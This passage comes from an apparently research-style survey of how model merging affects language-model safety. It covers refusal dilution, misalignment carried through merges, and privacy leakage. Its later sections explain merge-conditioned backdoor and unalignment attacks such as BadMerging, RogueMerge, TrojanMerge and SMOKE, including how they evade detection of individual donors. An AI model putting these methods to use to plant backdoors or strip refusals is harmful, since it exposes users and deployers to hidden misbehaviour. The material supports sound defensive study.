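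TIES kept most of the refusals even when the chat model had a merge weight of only 0.1. This is probably because TIES averages only the changes that survive trimming and agree in sign. Suppose the chat model raised a parameter by 0.4 and TIES trimmed WizardMath's change to the same parameter. At a merge weight of 0.1, task arithmetic adds 0.04. TIES averages only the remaining change, so it adds the full 0.4. A donor with a small merge weight can therefore influence the result much more than that weight suggests.

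Choosing the merge weight by mathematics score alone could easily produce an unsafe model. With task arithmetic, the best score was 50%, at chat weights of 0.2 and 0.3, and those models refused 28% and 30% of harmful questions. With DARE added, the best score was 58%, and that model refused 34%. The exception was TIES with DARE, whose best merge for mathematics also had the highest refusal rate, 86%.

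With only 50 questions, a measured rate of 58% is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 44% to 72%. The test for refusal was also crude. A program counted a reply as a refusal if it contained any phrase from a fixed list. It would count a reply that apologises and then gives the instructions anyway, and miss one that declines in unusual words. But the drop from 78% to 12% is too large for these problems to explain.

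### A chat model merged with its own base

Merging a chat model with the base model it came from involves no second specialist, so it shows the effect of dilution alone. Hu, Minixhofer and Collier (2025), in *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off*, studied such merges as a way to restore calibration, the match between how confident a model is and how often it is right. Chat training makes models badly overconfident. On a hard test of academic knowledge, the calibration error of Google's Gemma-3-12B was 0.02 for the base model and 0.53 for the chat version. An equal merge of the two had an error of 0.27. Its accuracy was 44.1%, higher than that of the base model (42.4%) or the chat version (39.8%).

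The researchers also measured safety with ToxiGen, a toxic language test in which a higher score means a safer model. The table shows those scores beside Gemma's results on IFEval, which tests how well a model follows explicit instructions.

| Merge weight of the chat version | ToxiGen, Gemma-3-12B | IFEval, Gemma-3-12B | ToxiGen, Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 43.2 | 19.4 | 60.3 |
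| 0.3 | 43.2 | 35.5 | 58.0 |
| 0.5 | 43.3 | 47.5 | 58.5 |
| 0.7 | 54.6 | 55.5 | 58.3 |
| 0.9 | 58.2 | 76.2 | 58.1 |
| 1 (chat version) | 86.4 | 77.1 | 82.8 |

Giving the base model a tenth of the weight in the merge removed about two-thirds of the ToxiGen gain from chat training in Gemma and all of it in Qwen. Gemma's ability to follow instructions barely changed. A developer could therefore replace a chat model with a better-calibrated merge, see no loss in ordinary use and not notice that the merge was less safe.

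ToxiGen doesn't count refusals, though, and Llama-2-7B-Chat kept all its refusals at a merge weight of 0.9. Gemma's base model and its first three merges also had identical scores, which suggests that the test could not distinguish them. The results show that dilution can affect one safety measure long before it affects general ability, but they don't show how often these merges would refuse a dangerous request.

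### Merges that keep refusing

Zhe, Tan and colleagues (August 2026) found almost no loss of safety on plain harmful requests in *A Single Suffix to Break Them All*. They fine-tuned six chat models, including Llama-2-7B-Chat, on five ordinary datasets of general instructions, code and mathematics. For each chat model, they merged every pair of the five fine-tuned models and tested the ten merged models on these requests. Merges of the 7-billion and 13-billion Llama-2 models gave harmful answers to 0% of the requests. For each of the other four chat models, the merges averaged no more than 4%.

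This is consistent with the results for WizardMath. Here the donors all started from a chat model that already refused, so refusal was not confined to one donor's task vector. The researchers fine-tuned for only one pass through each dataset at a low learning rate, and each donor still refused almost everything before merging, so none could weaken the others' refusals. WizardMath, by contrast, came from the base model and never had the chat model's safety training.

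Yang, Jin and colleagues (2025) found much the same in *Mix Data or Merge Models?*, which merged donors further trained for helpfulness, honesty or harmlessness. The donors in each merge all started from the same chat model. On the safety test SALAD-Bench, the original Llama-3-8B-Instruct scored 91.2, and merges made with 13 different methods scored from 88.0 to 92.2. The original Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 scored 78.1, and its merges scored from 80.1 to 84.4. The improvement is not surprising, because some of the donors had extra training in harmlessness.

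A lower refusal rate can be an improvement if the model is refusing fewer harmless requests. Yang, Jin and colleagues also tested for this with OR-Bench, on which Llama-3-8B-Instruct did poorly, scoring 27.0. The merge with the lowest safety score (88.0) scored 70.0 on OR-Bench, so it lost about 3 points on safety and gained 43 on OR-Bench. Cong and colleagues measured only refusals of harmful questions, so their results can't show whether any of their merges had a similar trade-off.

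### When refusal crowds out other safety skills

Refusal can also dominate a merged model too strongly. In *Asymmetric Collapse in Model Merging*, Choudhary, Fonseca and colleagues (2026) merged two models derived from Gemma-3-1B-IT, a small chat model, that had learned different safety skills. The grader had learned to rate medical prompts on a four-level scale of harmfulness. The refuser had learned to decline jailbreaks, which are harmful requests worded to get around safety training. All the merges gave the two models equal weight.

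| Model | Prompts graded correctly | Jailbreaks refused | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.3% | 28.7% | 92.9% |
| Grader | 77.0% | 0.8% | 100.0% |
| Refuser | 0.8% | 88.0% | 73.8% |
| Merge by plain averaging | 12.7% | 81.1% | 81.0% |
| Merge by TIES | 0.6% | 82.2% | 74.3% |
| Merge by TIES with DARE | 0.8% | 85.3% | 72.9% |

The merged models resisted jailbreaks nearly as well as the refuser, though the grader refused almost none. But they lost the ability to grade. Guessing at random among four levels would be right 25% of the time, so the merged models probably often failed to give a usable grade. A hospital could not use such a model to sort incoming questions by risk, even though it would look very safe on a test of refusals.

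The two task vectors hardly conflicted in direction, with a cosine similarity of 0.011, where 0 means unrelated and −1 means opposite. But the refuser's changes were four to five times as large as the grader's in every layer. The refuser had trained on almost 262,000 examples and the grader on about 9,000. When the two donors pushed a weight in opposite directions, the refuser's change was larger 73.5% of the time, so TIES used the refuser's direction in those cases.

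To test this explanation, the researchers trained a new refuser on only 9,000 examples. On its own, it refused 77.0% of jailbreaks. After merging with the grader, the model refused 58.8% with plain averaging and 69.2% with TIES. Adding DARE to TIES lowered the refusal rate to 29.2%, about the same as the starting model's, and raised the share of prompts graded correctly to 20.0%. Size clearly matters, but it doesn't explain everything, because the other methods graded no more than 10.5% of prompts correctly. The smaller dataset also made the refuser weaker on its own, so the experiment changed two things at once. All these results come from one pair of donors built on a model with only a billion weights.

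When someone merges a chat model with a specialist, the sizes of the two task vectors could matter as much as their merge weights. Safety training may disappear if it was light and the specialist has changed a lot, but it may survive in the opposite case.

### Donors that bring harmful behaviour with them

WizardMath mostly lacked safety training, but other donors have picked up harmful behaviour that the person merging them doesn't know about. Hammoud, Michieli and colleagues studied this case in *Model Merging and Safety Alignment: One Bad Model Spoils the Bunch* (2024) and showed, according to Choudhary and colleagues, that merging a misaligned model with aligned ones can compromise safety. Zhe and colleagues describe the result as contamination, in which the merged model inherits unsafe behaviour from one donor.

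However, one unsafe donor model does not always make the merged model unsafe. *On Emergent Capabilities and Model Merging* (Zhou and Rodolà, September 2026) examines merges of models with emergent misalignment, a side effect of fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples. For instance, a model trained to give bad medical advice may also start giving harmful answers to questions unrelated to medicine.

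The researchers merged an adapter trained on bad medical advice with either an adapter trained on risky financial advice or a harmless adapter scaled to the same size. A second language model then judged the answers to general questions. The table shows how much of the broad misalignment remained. For the merge of two misaligned adapters, 100% is the weighted average of their separate misalignment rates. For the merge with the harmless adapter, 100% is the medical adapter's rate alone.

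| Merge weight of the partner | Qwen2.5-14B, misaligned partner | Qwen2.5-14B, harmless partner | Llama-3.1-8B, misaligned partner | Llama-3.1-8B, harmless partner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 89% | 78% | 92% | 77% |
| 0.3 | 83% | 37% | 88% | 19% |
| 0.5 | 95% | 1% | 92% | 1% |

Merging two misaligned adapters preserved 83% to 96% of the misaligned behaviour at every weight tested. The adapters had learned different bad advice, but both were broadly misaligned, so averaging them hardly weakened the misalignment. Merging a misaligned adapter equally with a harmless one almost removed it. Merging therefore dilutes misalignment much as it dilutes refusal, and one misaligned donor among several harmless ones may do little damage if its merge weight is small.

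Merging with a harmless adapter usually weakened broad misalignment more than narrow harmful behaviour, which is harder to notice. When the harmless adapter had a merge weight of 0.4, the Qwen model kept only 10% of its broad misalignment but 37% of its tendency to give bad medical advice. Zhou and Rodolà made 28 such comparisons, using four adapters and seven merge weights. The narrow behaviour survived significantly better in 22 of them, and the broad behaviour did in none. So someone who merges a suspect donor with harmless ones and then asks the result a few general questions may conclude that the problem has gone, when the model could still give a patient dangerous advice.

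Merging with a strongly aligned partner can remove both the broad and the narrow misalignment. When the researchers repeated the experiment without scaling the partners to equal size, a 10% share of one adapter trained for a retrieval task eliminated both. They tested only adapters, so merges of whole models may behave differently.

Merging two harmless donors could in principle produce a harmful behaviour that neither had. Zhou and Rodolà's other experiment is weak evidence against this. It used models that answer questions about another model's internal activations. A model trained on two such tasks together recovered a secret word from the other model 23.7% of the time, while models trained on either task alone did so at most 9.5% of the time. Merging the two single-task models gave a success rate of only 6.2% to 12.6%. Merging did not recreate the ability that had needed joint training,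 but a harmful ability might behave differently from this useful one.

### Why the studies disagree

The results differ mostly because of the choice of donors. Refusal weakened when one donor lacked it, as with WizardMath or a base model, and survived when every donor had inherited it from the same chat model. Neither result is typical of merging. People who pick models from the Hub for their skills may not know how much safety training each one had, or whether its developer started from the base or the chat version.

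Safety may change sharply with the merge weights, and studies that test only equal merges measure it at a single point. When Llama-2-7B-Chat and WizardMath were merged by task arithmetic, the refusal rate rose from 32% at a chat weight of 0.4 to 58% at 0.5. A researcher who tested only 0.4 would call the merge unsafe, but would see hardly any loss of safety if they tested only weights of 0.7 and above.

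The effect of the merging method depends on which donor has the behaviour. In Cong and colleagues' merges, TIES preserved far more refusals than task arithmetic when the chat model had a small merge weight. In Zhou and Rodolà's merges, however, TIES was among the methods that removed the most misalignment. When the harmless partner had a merge weight of 0.1, plain averaging kept 85% of the Qwen adapter's broad misalignment, and TIES kept 48%. Both results would make sense if TIES gives a donor with a small merge weight more influence than plain averaging does. That donor was the chat model in the first study and the harmless adapter in the second. Neither study tested this explanation, and the two may have used different versions of TIES.

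The tests also measure different things. Cong and colleagues checked replies for refusal wording, while Zhe and colleagues had a language model judge whether replies were harmful. A merged model that gives a vague or garbled answer to a dangerous request fails the first test but passes the second.

Both of these measurements used plain requests, which may not be enough. Zhe and colleagues used such requests only as a baseline, and the jailbreaks they designed often worked on the same merged models. *When Skills Meet Safety* (2026) compares chat models merged with specialist skills and reports that the effect of merging on answers to fixed safety questions depends on the base model. It also finds that two merged models can give similar results on these questions but differ greatly when someone adapts the wording to get past their safety training. A low rate of harmful answers to plain requests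 therefore shows that a merged model is safe for ordinary users, but is weak evidence of how it would respond to someone determined to misuse it.

### Does a public base model set a "safety floor"?

Hu and colleagues recognise that merging a chat model with its base can weaken safety training, but they argue that this adds no new risk. They call the base model the "Safety Floor" and hold that any merge of it with the chat model is at least as safe as the base, which anyone can already download.

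The researchers' own measurements don't quite support the claim that a merge is never less safe. On ToxiGen, where a lower score is worse, all nine Qwen merges scored 57.8 to 59.3, below the base model's 60.3. All nine Gemma merges scored 57.2 to 58.8 on WMDP, a test of hazardous knowledge where a higher score is more worrying, compared with 56.2 for their base. These gaps are small and may be noise. But nothing in the mathematics of merging prevents a merged model from doing worse than both its donors on one test, even if it does better than both on another.

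A bigger problem is that the argument ignores usefulness. A base model is trained to continue text and often doesn't do what the user asks. Gemma's base scored 19.4 on following instructions and solved 16.3% of a set of hard mathematics problems. The merge with a tenth of its weight from the base scored 76.2 and solved 55.1%. If its safety training has also weakened, such a model could help a criminal much more than the base model could, even with a similar safety score.

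For deliberate misuse, a better comparison is with uncensored models, which are chat models whose refusals someone has already removed. *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) identified 12,360 repositories on the Hub connected with removing safety training. Of these, 3,471 held original uncensored models, 8,164 held compressed copies and 547 held merges. Song and Zheng point out that subtracting the task vector for safety from a chat model, which takes only arithmetic, can also undo its safety training. Someone who wants a capable model that doesn't refuse already has many to choose from, so one more accidentally weakened merge adds little to the risk of deliberate misuse. This supports Hu and colleagues' conclusion about misuse, but the reason is the availability of uncensored chat models rather than of base models.

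Even this version of the argument works only if an uncensored model of similar ability already exists, and merging is one way people create new ones. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025), a study of uncensored models in cybercrime, counted 744 made by merging. One of them, Cognitron-8B, combines two uncensored models with a third that specialises in reasoning. The merged models tended to be about as uncensored as a blend of their donors would suggest, so adding a skill this way may make the result somewhat less willing to answer harmful requests than its uncensored donors.

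The floor also applies only to merges between a chat model and its base. Zhou and Rodolà started from Qwen and Llama chat models that gave no misaligned answers before they added the harmful adapters. A merge that still gives bad medical advice is therefore less safe than the public model it was built from.

The argument is weakest for users who expect a safe model. They would otherwise have used the chat model, so the merge should be compared with that, not with a less safe base model available elsewhere. Suppose a company runs a homework helper for teenagers on Llama-2-7B-Chat and replaces it with an equal task-arithmetic merge with WizardMath to improve its mathematics. On Cong and colleagues' figures, the share of harmful questions that the helper fails to refuse would rise from 22% to 42%. The teenagers didn't choose the merge and probably have no way of knowing about it. Hu and colleagues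 warn that anyone who uses their method should first thoroughly test the merged model's safety, accuracy and calibration.

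## Donor models built to make a merge unsafe

A contributor can also design a donor model to make other people's merges unsafe. The donor has to be good enough at some task for people to want it, and its harmful behaviour has to survive the merge. The contributor can't see the other donors, the merging method or the merge weights, but does know the base model, because anyone can download it.

Researchers have studied two kinds of harm. With a backdoor, the merged model misbehaves only when its input contains a trigger, such as a rare word or a small patch in an image. With a general loss of safety, it answers harmful requests from anyone. (An attacker can also build a donor that makes a merge leak training data, which is a separate harm.)

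### The first backdoor designed for merging

Merging dilutes a backdoor just as it dilutes a fingerprint. In *BadMerging*, Zhang, Chi and colleagues (2024) measured this effect in CLIP image-recognition models by merging one backdoored donor with five clean ones. The trigger was a patch covering 1% of the image, and the attack succeeded if the merged model gave a patched image the label the attacker had chosen. The table shows the success rates for a donor trained to recognise everyday objects. AdaMerging learns a separate merge weight for each layer.

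| Backdoor | Donor alone | Task arithmetic | TIES | AdaMerging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets (a standard backdoor) | 100% | 5% | 2% | 4% |
| Dynamic Backdoor (the best earlier one) | 100% | 21% | 13% | 28% |
| BadMerging | 100% | 98% | 99% | 99% |

The older backdoors worked every time in the donor but mostly stopped working after the merge. BadMerging still worked because its patch already tends to mislead the public base model, so the attack doesn't depend entirely on the donor's weight in the merge. The attack needed both the special patch and the special training of the donor. With task arithmetic, it succeeded 18% of the time without the training and 22% of the time without the special patch.

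The attacker can also target a task that someone else's donor model was trained for. In one example, a donor trained on everyday objects makes the merged model classify a speed-limit sign as a stop sign. Such attacks succeeded at least 89% of the time with every merging method tested.

The backdoor hardly affected accuracy in normal use, which averaged 76.4% for the backdoored merge and 76.5% for a clean one. Adding donors weakened the attack only slightly, from 100% success with two donors to 92.5% with eight. On a larger CLIP model, the success rate was about 8 to 10 percentage points lower.

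### The role of the shared base model

Pawlak, Dubiński and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Vectors*, isolated the backdoor by subtracting one model from another:

backdoor vector = θ_backdoored − θ_clean

Both models are fine-tuned from the same base for the same task, so the difference between their weights comes mostly from the backdoor. Adding this difference to a clean model installs the backdoor, and subtracting it weakens the attack.

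Backdoor vectors made with BadMerging resembled each other more (cosine similarity 0.60 to 0.72) than those made with an ordinary patch (0.39 to 0.47). Adding one backdoor vector could also strengthen a different attack. Pawlak and colleagues concluded that these attacks exploit weaknesses already in the base model, and that the root cause is the attacker's full access to its weights. Withdrawing that access would end this kind of merging, because everyone who fine-tunes a donor needs the base model. Guo and colleagues used the same access to reverse the changes meant to make models unmergeable.

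Weaknesses in the base model don't fully explain why backdoors survive merging, because Pawlak and colleagues also made one survive using an ordinary patch that exploited no such weakness. In their main experiments, they merged one backdoored image model with nine clean ones trained for the same task, so it is unclear how far the analysis applies to language models.

### Backdoors in merged language models

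*LoBAM* (2024) then adapted the idea to image models fine-tuned with LoRA, a common type of adapter, which takes less compute to train than a whole model. In *Merge Hijacking*, Yuan, Xu and colleagues (2025) attacked three language models: Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen-7B. The trigger was a rare word, and the attack succeeded if the merged model replied with a fixed word instead of doing its task.

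In the main tests, Yuan and colleagues merged one backdoored donor with two clean ones, using task arithmetic, DARE and two other methods. The backdoor worked more than 90% of the time on all three donors' tasks. With Llama-3-8B and task arithmetic, it worked every time. That merge scored 74.4% on the backdoored donor's task, compared with 77.8% for a clean merge, and lost at most one point on the other two tasks.

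The attack's success rate stayed at 100% as the number of donors rose from two to six. It dropped when the backdoored donor had a low merge weight, but was still high at a weight of 0.2 in a three-donor merge. Yuan and colleagues also merged their donor with two public mathematics models, one of them from Nvidia, and reported that the attack still worked.

In *RogueMerge*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) later adapted Merge Hijacking to compare it with their own attack, but the Merge Hijacking backdoor never worked after merging. Both teams used Llama-3-8B and task arithmetic, but they trained their donors very differently. Yuan and colleagues trained each clean donor on 500 examples of short classification tasks. Zhang, He and colleagues used 20,000 examples per donor, covering subjects such as mathematics and medicine, and their backdoored model had to produce a complete web address. The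 larger changes in the other donors may have overwhelmed the backdoor, or the team may have tuned the older attack less carefully than its own. In either case, the earlier success rate of over 90% may not apply to merges of heavily trained donors.

### A single donor that weakens the whole merge

RogueMerge produces both backdoors and more general failures. Zhang, He and colleagues merged one malicious donor, which posed as a general instruction-following model, with three clean ones. They tested four attacks:

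- **Backdoor.** A trigger word makes the model output a chosen web address.
- **Prompt injection.** Text given to the model contains an instruction that overrides the original one.
- **Jailbreaking.** The model answers a jailbreak. For this test, the researchers added a fifth donor with extra safety training.
- **System prompt extraction.** The model reveals the hidden instructions that a company has given its chat service.

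The table shows success rates for Llama-3-8B, averaged across four merging methods, including task arithmetic and TIES. "Similar prompts" resemble those the attacker used to build the donor, and "different prompts" come from other sources. None of the test prompts were in the attacker's data.

| Attack | Similar prompts, clean merge | Similar prompts, malicious donor | Different prompts, clean merge | Different prompts, malicious donor |
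|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoor | 0% | 100% | 0% | 99% |
| Prompt injection | 30% | 48% | 35% | 47% |
| Jailbreaking | 2% | 77% | 27% | 68% |
| System prompt extraction | 8% | 78% | 8% | 79% |

The jailbreaking result shows that one donor can outweigh another added specifically for safety. Prompt injection improved much less. Zhang, He and colleagues attribute this to the model's limited ability, since an injected mathematics problem counts as a success only if the model solves it.

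The attack also worked on Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen3 and Granite-3.3-8B, and it remained effective at merge weights from 0.25 to 0.4. Jailbreaking success fell from 88% to 64% as the researchers added donors to reach five merged tasks. In another test, the attacker's donor came from the original Llama-3-8B, while the other donors came from a version with extra pretraining. Backdoor success fell from 99% to 84%, and jailbreaking success hardly changed.

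Benchmark scores would not reveal the malicious donor. With task arithmetic, clean merges averaged 123% of the base model's performance, and compromised merges scored 128% to 133%. Someone choosing donors by benchmark results might therefore prefer the malicious one.

Testing the donor for safety would work better. Zhang, He and colleagues acknowledge that all of these attacks except the backdoor work without a trigger, so anyone who tried suitable harmful prompts on the donor alone would see the problem. They suggest that an attacker could hide the behaviour by making it depend on a trigger.

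### Donors that become harmful only after merging

Other attacks keep the harmful behaviour out of the individual donors. *From Purity to Peril* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) demonstrated this with a method called MergeBackdoor, in which the attacker controls all the donors. The trigger works no more often than chance before merging, but nearly every time afterwards. The researchers tested the attack on image models, the older language model BERT, Llama-2-7B-Chat and Mistral-7B. They merged the donors by plain averaging, task arithmetic, TIES and DARE, and the attack also worked with more than two donors.

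In *When Safe Models Merge into Danger*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) present TrojanMerge, an attack that needs no trigger. Each of two donors contains part of a change that damages refusal, and merging them completes the change. Each part is disguised so that the donor still refuses most harmful requests by itself.

Three of the study's nine models are base models and the other six are donors, so there were only three pairs to merge. The merges used task arithmetic. The table shows how often each model gave a harmful answer to a set of 520 harmful requests.

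| Model family | First donor, original and altered | Second donor, original and altered | Merge of originals | Merge of altered donors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 3.1%, 26.3% | 8.1%, 29.0% | 1.9% | 71.9% |
| Llama 3 | 1.0%, 23.3% | 1.9%, 3.1% | 3.1% | 81.0% |
| Mistral | 25.0%, 23.1% | 21.9%, 26.2% | 24.0% | 85.4% |

The paper gives 85.4% as its highest figure, but a TIES merge of the Llama 3 donors reached 88.1%. The average rate across the three pairs was between 74% and 79% for each of the four merging methods: task arithmetic, DARE, TIES and the newer KnOTS.

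Li, Zhang and colleagues describe the altered donors as about as safe as the originals, which is fair for the Mistral pair, but three of the four Llama donors became much less safe. The first Llama 3 donor, for example, went from answering 1.0% of harmful requests to answering 23.3%. A careful tester would notice a rate that high, although someone who tried only a few requests might not.

The alteration also reduced ordinary ability. On MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, the donors lost 5 to 16 points, and the merged models scored 7 to 10 points lower than merges of the originals. This makes the donors less attractive to anyone who compares their scores with those of similar models.

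The rate also depends on the merge weights. Where the paper doesn't specify the merging settings, the researchers used those that made the merged model most harmful. A real attacker can't choose the settings, but the most harmful ones were close to a plain average, which is a common choice. When the Mistral merge gave one donor nine-tenths of the weight, the rate fell from about 85% to 47%. When the Llama 3 merge applied the combined changes at 40% of full strength, the rate was 20%.

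MergeBackdoor, presented at a security conference in August 2025, explored whether someone could craft models that look harmless separately but compromise a merge. Eight months later, Li, Zhang and colleagues wrote in TrojanMerge that no existing work had done so. TrojanMerge's narrower contribution is to extend the idea from backdoors to a general loss of refusal, which needs no trigger and affects every user of the merged model.

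Both attacks require the person merging to choose several of the attacker's models, but an attack called SMOKE needs only one. *Towards Merging-conditional Backdoor Unalignment against Large Language Models* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a donor that refuses harmful requests when it runs alone, even if they contain the trigger. After the donor is merged with ordinary ones, the merged model answers harmful requests that contain the trigger.

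The earlier example of refusal scores, where a positive score means the model refuses, shows how this is possible. Suppose the malicious donor scores +5 on a plain harmful request and +0.5 on one with the trigger, so it refuses both. If merging lowers both scores by 2, the merged model still refuses the plain request (+3) but answers the triggered one (−1.5).

Chen and colleagues prove a general version of this. If the other donors and the merging method can move the weights by at most ρ, the malicious donor's weights must lie within ρ of the boundary between refusing and answering triggered requests, or the merged model will still refuse them. The proof assumes that some possible merge pushes the donor across the boundary, so only experiments can show how often real merges do.

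In the experiments, they usually did. The researchers built malicious donors from Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen-3.5-9B, and merged each with one or two ordinary donors by task arithmetic, TIES and DARE. None of the malicious donors answered any of the 120 harmful test requests when it ran alone. After merging, the models answered 86% to 96% of the requests with the trigger. Without it, the Qwen merges refused everything, but the Llama merges answered 8% to 18%, compared with 2.5% for clean merges. (The researchers judged success mainly by keywords, so these rates are approximate.)

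### What testing donors one at a time can miss

How useful it is to test a donor on its own depends on the attack. The table is for a tester who tries ordinary tasks and plain harmful requests but doesn't know the trigger.

| Attack | Donors the attacker supplies | Test of each donor alone | Test of the merged model |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadMerging, Merge Hijacking | One | Looks normal | Looks normal |
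| RogueMerge, jailbreaking | One | Shows the problem | Shows the problem |
| MergeBackdoor | All | Looks normal | Looks normal |
| TrojanMerge | Both | Shows weaker refusal in some donors | Shows the problem |
| SMOKE | One | Looks normal | Looks nearly normal |

Someone merging models therefore can't assume the result is safe just because every donor passed. TrojanMerge is easy to detect after merging, since even 20 harmful requests would probably produce more than 10 harmful answers. But the tester has to use the exact model they plan to publish, because a trial merge with different weights could look much safer.

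Testing the merged model can miss a backdoor. Yuan and colleagues' trigger was a rare word that a tester would be unlikely to include by chance. Backdoor detection tools could help, but MergeBackdoor and SMOKE evade some of them when the tools are run only on the donors. Wang, Wang and colleagues report that existing detectors did not effectively identify anomalies in their donors before merging.

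For SMOKE, Chen and colleagues tested BEAT, a detector meant to separate triggered prompts from ordinary ones. BEAT scored 50% to 57% on the malicious donors and 94% to 100% on the merged models, where 50% is no better than guessing and 100% is perfect separation. The low scores are unsurprising because the trigger had no effect on the donors' answers. The high scores came from a test that included prompts with the trigger, so they suggest that a company running the merged model could catch an attack when it happens, but not that a check before publication would find an unknown trigger.

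### How realistic the attacks are

These papers show what an attacker could do, but none reports a case in which someone used such an attack in a real repository. The researchers built the malicious donors themselves, even when they merged them with models that other people had published. The lack of reported cases is not very reassuring, because ordinary users would see no sign of a working backdoor.

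Some of the attack's assumptions are reasonable. The attacker needs the base model, which is public, and enough computing power to fine-tune it. People also merge strangers' models. Chen and colleagues counted more than 160 merges derived from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct alone.

Getting people to choose the malicious donor is harder, because it competes with many others for the same task. The studies assume that people have already chosen it, so a success rate of 95% means 95% of triggered requests to a compromised merge, not 95% of attempts to compromise one. TrojanMerge is the least realistic here, because the person merging has to pick both of the attacker's models and, in the published tests, nothing else. Its losses on MMLU make that choice even less likely. BadMerging, Merge Hijacking, RogueMerge and SMOKE need the person to pick only one malicious donor.

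Real merges can also be larger or more complicated than the tested ones. SMOKE's tests used at most three donors, and RogueMerge's used about five. Some models on the Hub list dozens of parents, so a malicious donor might contribute very little to them. Merging the merged model again would probably weaken an ordinary backdoor, but it could also activate a dormant one. These experiments don't show which is more likely.

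The attacker also needs a motive. A backdoor that only makes a public merge answer harmful questions adds little, because uncensored models are already available. Backdoors are more useful against a system that someone else relies on. An attacker could put the trigger in a document that a company's assistant will read, or on a road sign in front of a camera. System prompt extraction is also aimed at information that the attacker couldn't get by running a model at home. A general loss of refusal exposes every user to harmful answers, even if the attacker never uses the merged model.

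## How personal and membership information can leak through a merge

A merged model can leak personal details from a donor's training data only if the donor memorised them.

### How a fine-tuned model memorises data and leaks it

Fine-tuning raises the probability a model assigns to each word in the training text, given the words before it. Suppose a company fine-tunes a model on customer emails, one of which contains the sentence "Ana Ruiz has moved to 14 Mill Lane". After a few passes through the data, the model may have memorised the address, so that "14" is the most probable next word after "Ana Ruiz has moved to", and "Mill" is the most probable word after that.

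A model is more likely to memorise training data that is repeated. In *Exploring the Empirical Privacy Landscape of Synthetic Data*, Zhao, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two models on 5,000 synthetic medical records and 100 planted records that each contained an invented medicine name. They repeated some of the planted records up to 64 times. In general, the more copies of a record there were, the more easily its medicine name leaked.

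An attacker can extract some memorised text only by supplying the exact words that preceded it in training, so the attacker must already have part of the document. Other memorised text comes out in response to unrelated prompts, which is more serious. To test for this, Borkar, Jagielski and colleagues gave models 25,000 random snippets of web text and searched the replies for email addresses from the training data (*Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information*, 2025).

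Membership inference works because a model tends to predict its training text unusually well. Any model can also predict a cliché, so predictability alone is a poor guide. One standard test therefore compares the model with a reference model that never trained on the record. Another compares the record with slightly altered versions of itself. Both tests need the probabilities the model gives to words, which a chat service may not reveal. Researchers often report the results as an AUC, the chance that a test ranks a random training record above a random one from outside the training data. An AUC of 50% is no better than guessing.

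An attacker can combine the two methods by making a model generate a large amount of text and then using membership inference to pick out the parts that are probably real training data (Al Sahili, Chehab and Tajeddine, 2025, *On the Effectiveness of Membership Inference in Targeted Data Extraction*).

### Public and private donors

Merging adds almost nothing to the privacy risk from a public donor model, because anyone can already download the donor, read its word probabilities and query it without limit. If it refuses to give out personal details, they can fine-tune it to stop refusing.

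When a donor is private, like the customer-email model that the company in the earlier example merges with a donor from the Hub, outsiders can reach its memorised text only through the chat service's replies. But the company would also have exposed some of that text by putting the private model online without merging it. The effect of the merge is therefore the difference between what the merged service exposes and what the unmerged one would have exposed.

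If the company publishes the merged weights, it may give away the private donor altogether. When the merge is a weighted average of two donors, anyone who has the public donor and knows the merge weight α of the private one can solve for the private weights:

θ_private = (θ_merged − (1 − α)θ_public) / α

In the earlier two-weight example, an equal merge of donors A and B gave (1.1, 2.25). Someone who has that merge and donor B, (0.8, 2.6), can calculate A's weights as 2 × 1.1 − 0.8 = 1.4 and 2 × 2.25 − 2.6 = 1.9. Rounding in the stored weights would make the result approximate, and TIES prevents an exact solution because it discards some of each donor's changes. Even so, a company that publishes such a merge should assume it has published the private model too.

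| Donor with the personal data | What outsiders have | What merging adds to the risk |
|---|---|---|
| Public | The donor's own weights | Almost nothing |
| Private, merged model offered as a chat service | Text replies | Depends on the other donor |
| Private, merged weights published | Merged weights, and perhaps a way to calculate the donor's | A great deal |

The experiments below mostly concern the second case.

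### What averaging does to memorised text

Ordinary merging weakens whatever only one donor learned, including memorised text. Even a slight weakening can stop the merged model from reproducing a long passage, because it has to get every token (a word or part of a word) right. If a donor gives each of the ten tokens in an email address a probability of 99%, it produces the whole address about 90% of the time (0.99¹⁰). If merging lowers each probability to 80%, the merged model produces it only about 11% of the time (0.8¹⁰).

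*Fuse to Forget* (Zaman, Choshen and Srivastava, 2023) measured how much memorised text fades when models are merged. The researchers fine-tuned several copies of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, on news articles. They trained each copy ten times over on 3,000 passages, 1,000 of which were the same for every copy. They then averaged two, three or four of the copies.

The table shows how unpredictable a text is to each model, relative to the base model. A score of 1 means no change, and a lower score means the model has memorised the text better. The last column is each model's perplexity on unseen articles divided by the base model's, which puts it on roughly the same scale as the other columns.

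| Model | Passages only one donor saw | Passages every donor saw | Unseen articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| One donor | 0.22 | 0.22 | 1.50 |
| Average of two donors | 0.48 | 0.23 | 1.35 |
| Average of three | 0.66 | 0.24 | 1.30 |
| Average of four | 0.76 | 0.24 | 1.28 |
| One model trained on all four donors' data | 0.35 | 0.36 | 1.10 |

Each extra donor weakened the merged model's memory of unshared passages but hardly changed its memory of shared ones. This makes sense because donors that have all memorised a passage predict the same words, and averaging largely preserves those predictions. For unshared text, merging was also better for privacy than training one model on all the data.

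Two developers may unknowingly fine-tune their models on copies of the same scraped forum. If they do, a merge of those models may retain a forum post about as well as either donor does.

In the merge of three donors, the unshared training passages also had a lower surprise score than unseen articles, at 0.66 compared with 1.30. Longer training widened this gap. Unseen articles scored 1.4 times as high as unshared passages when each donor trained for five passes, and 3.4 times as high after twenty. Membership inference might therefore still work after a merge that has made extraction much harder.

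Zaman and colleagues measured probabilities but did not try to extract anything. They tested only GPT-2 and BERT models, which are small and old by current standards, and merged models only by averaging. TIES applies the changes it keeps at greater strength than averaging does, so it may preserve more memorised text.

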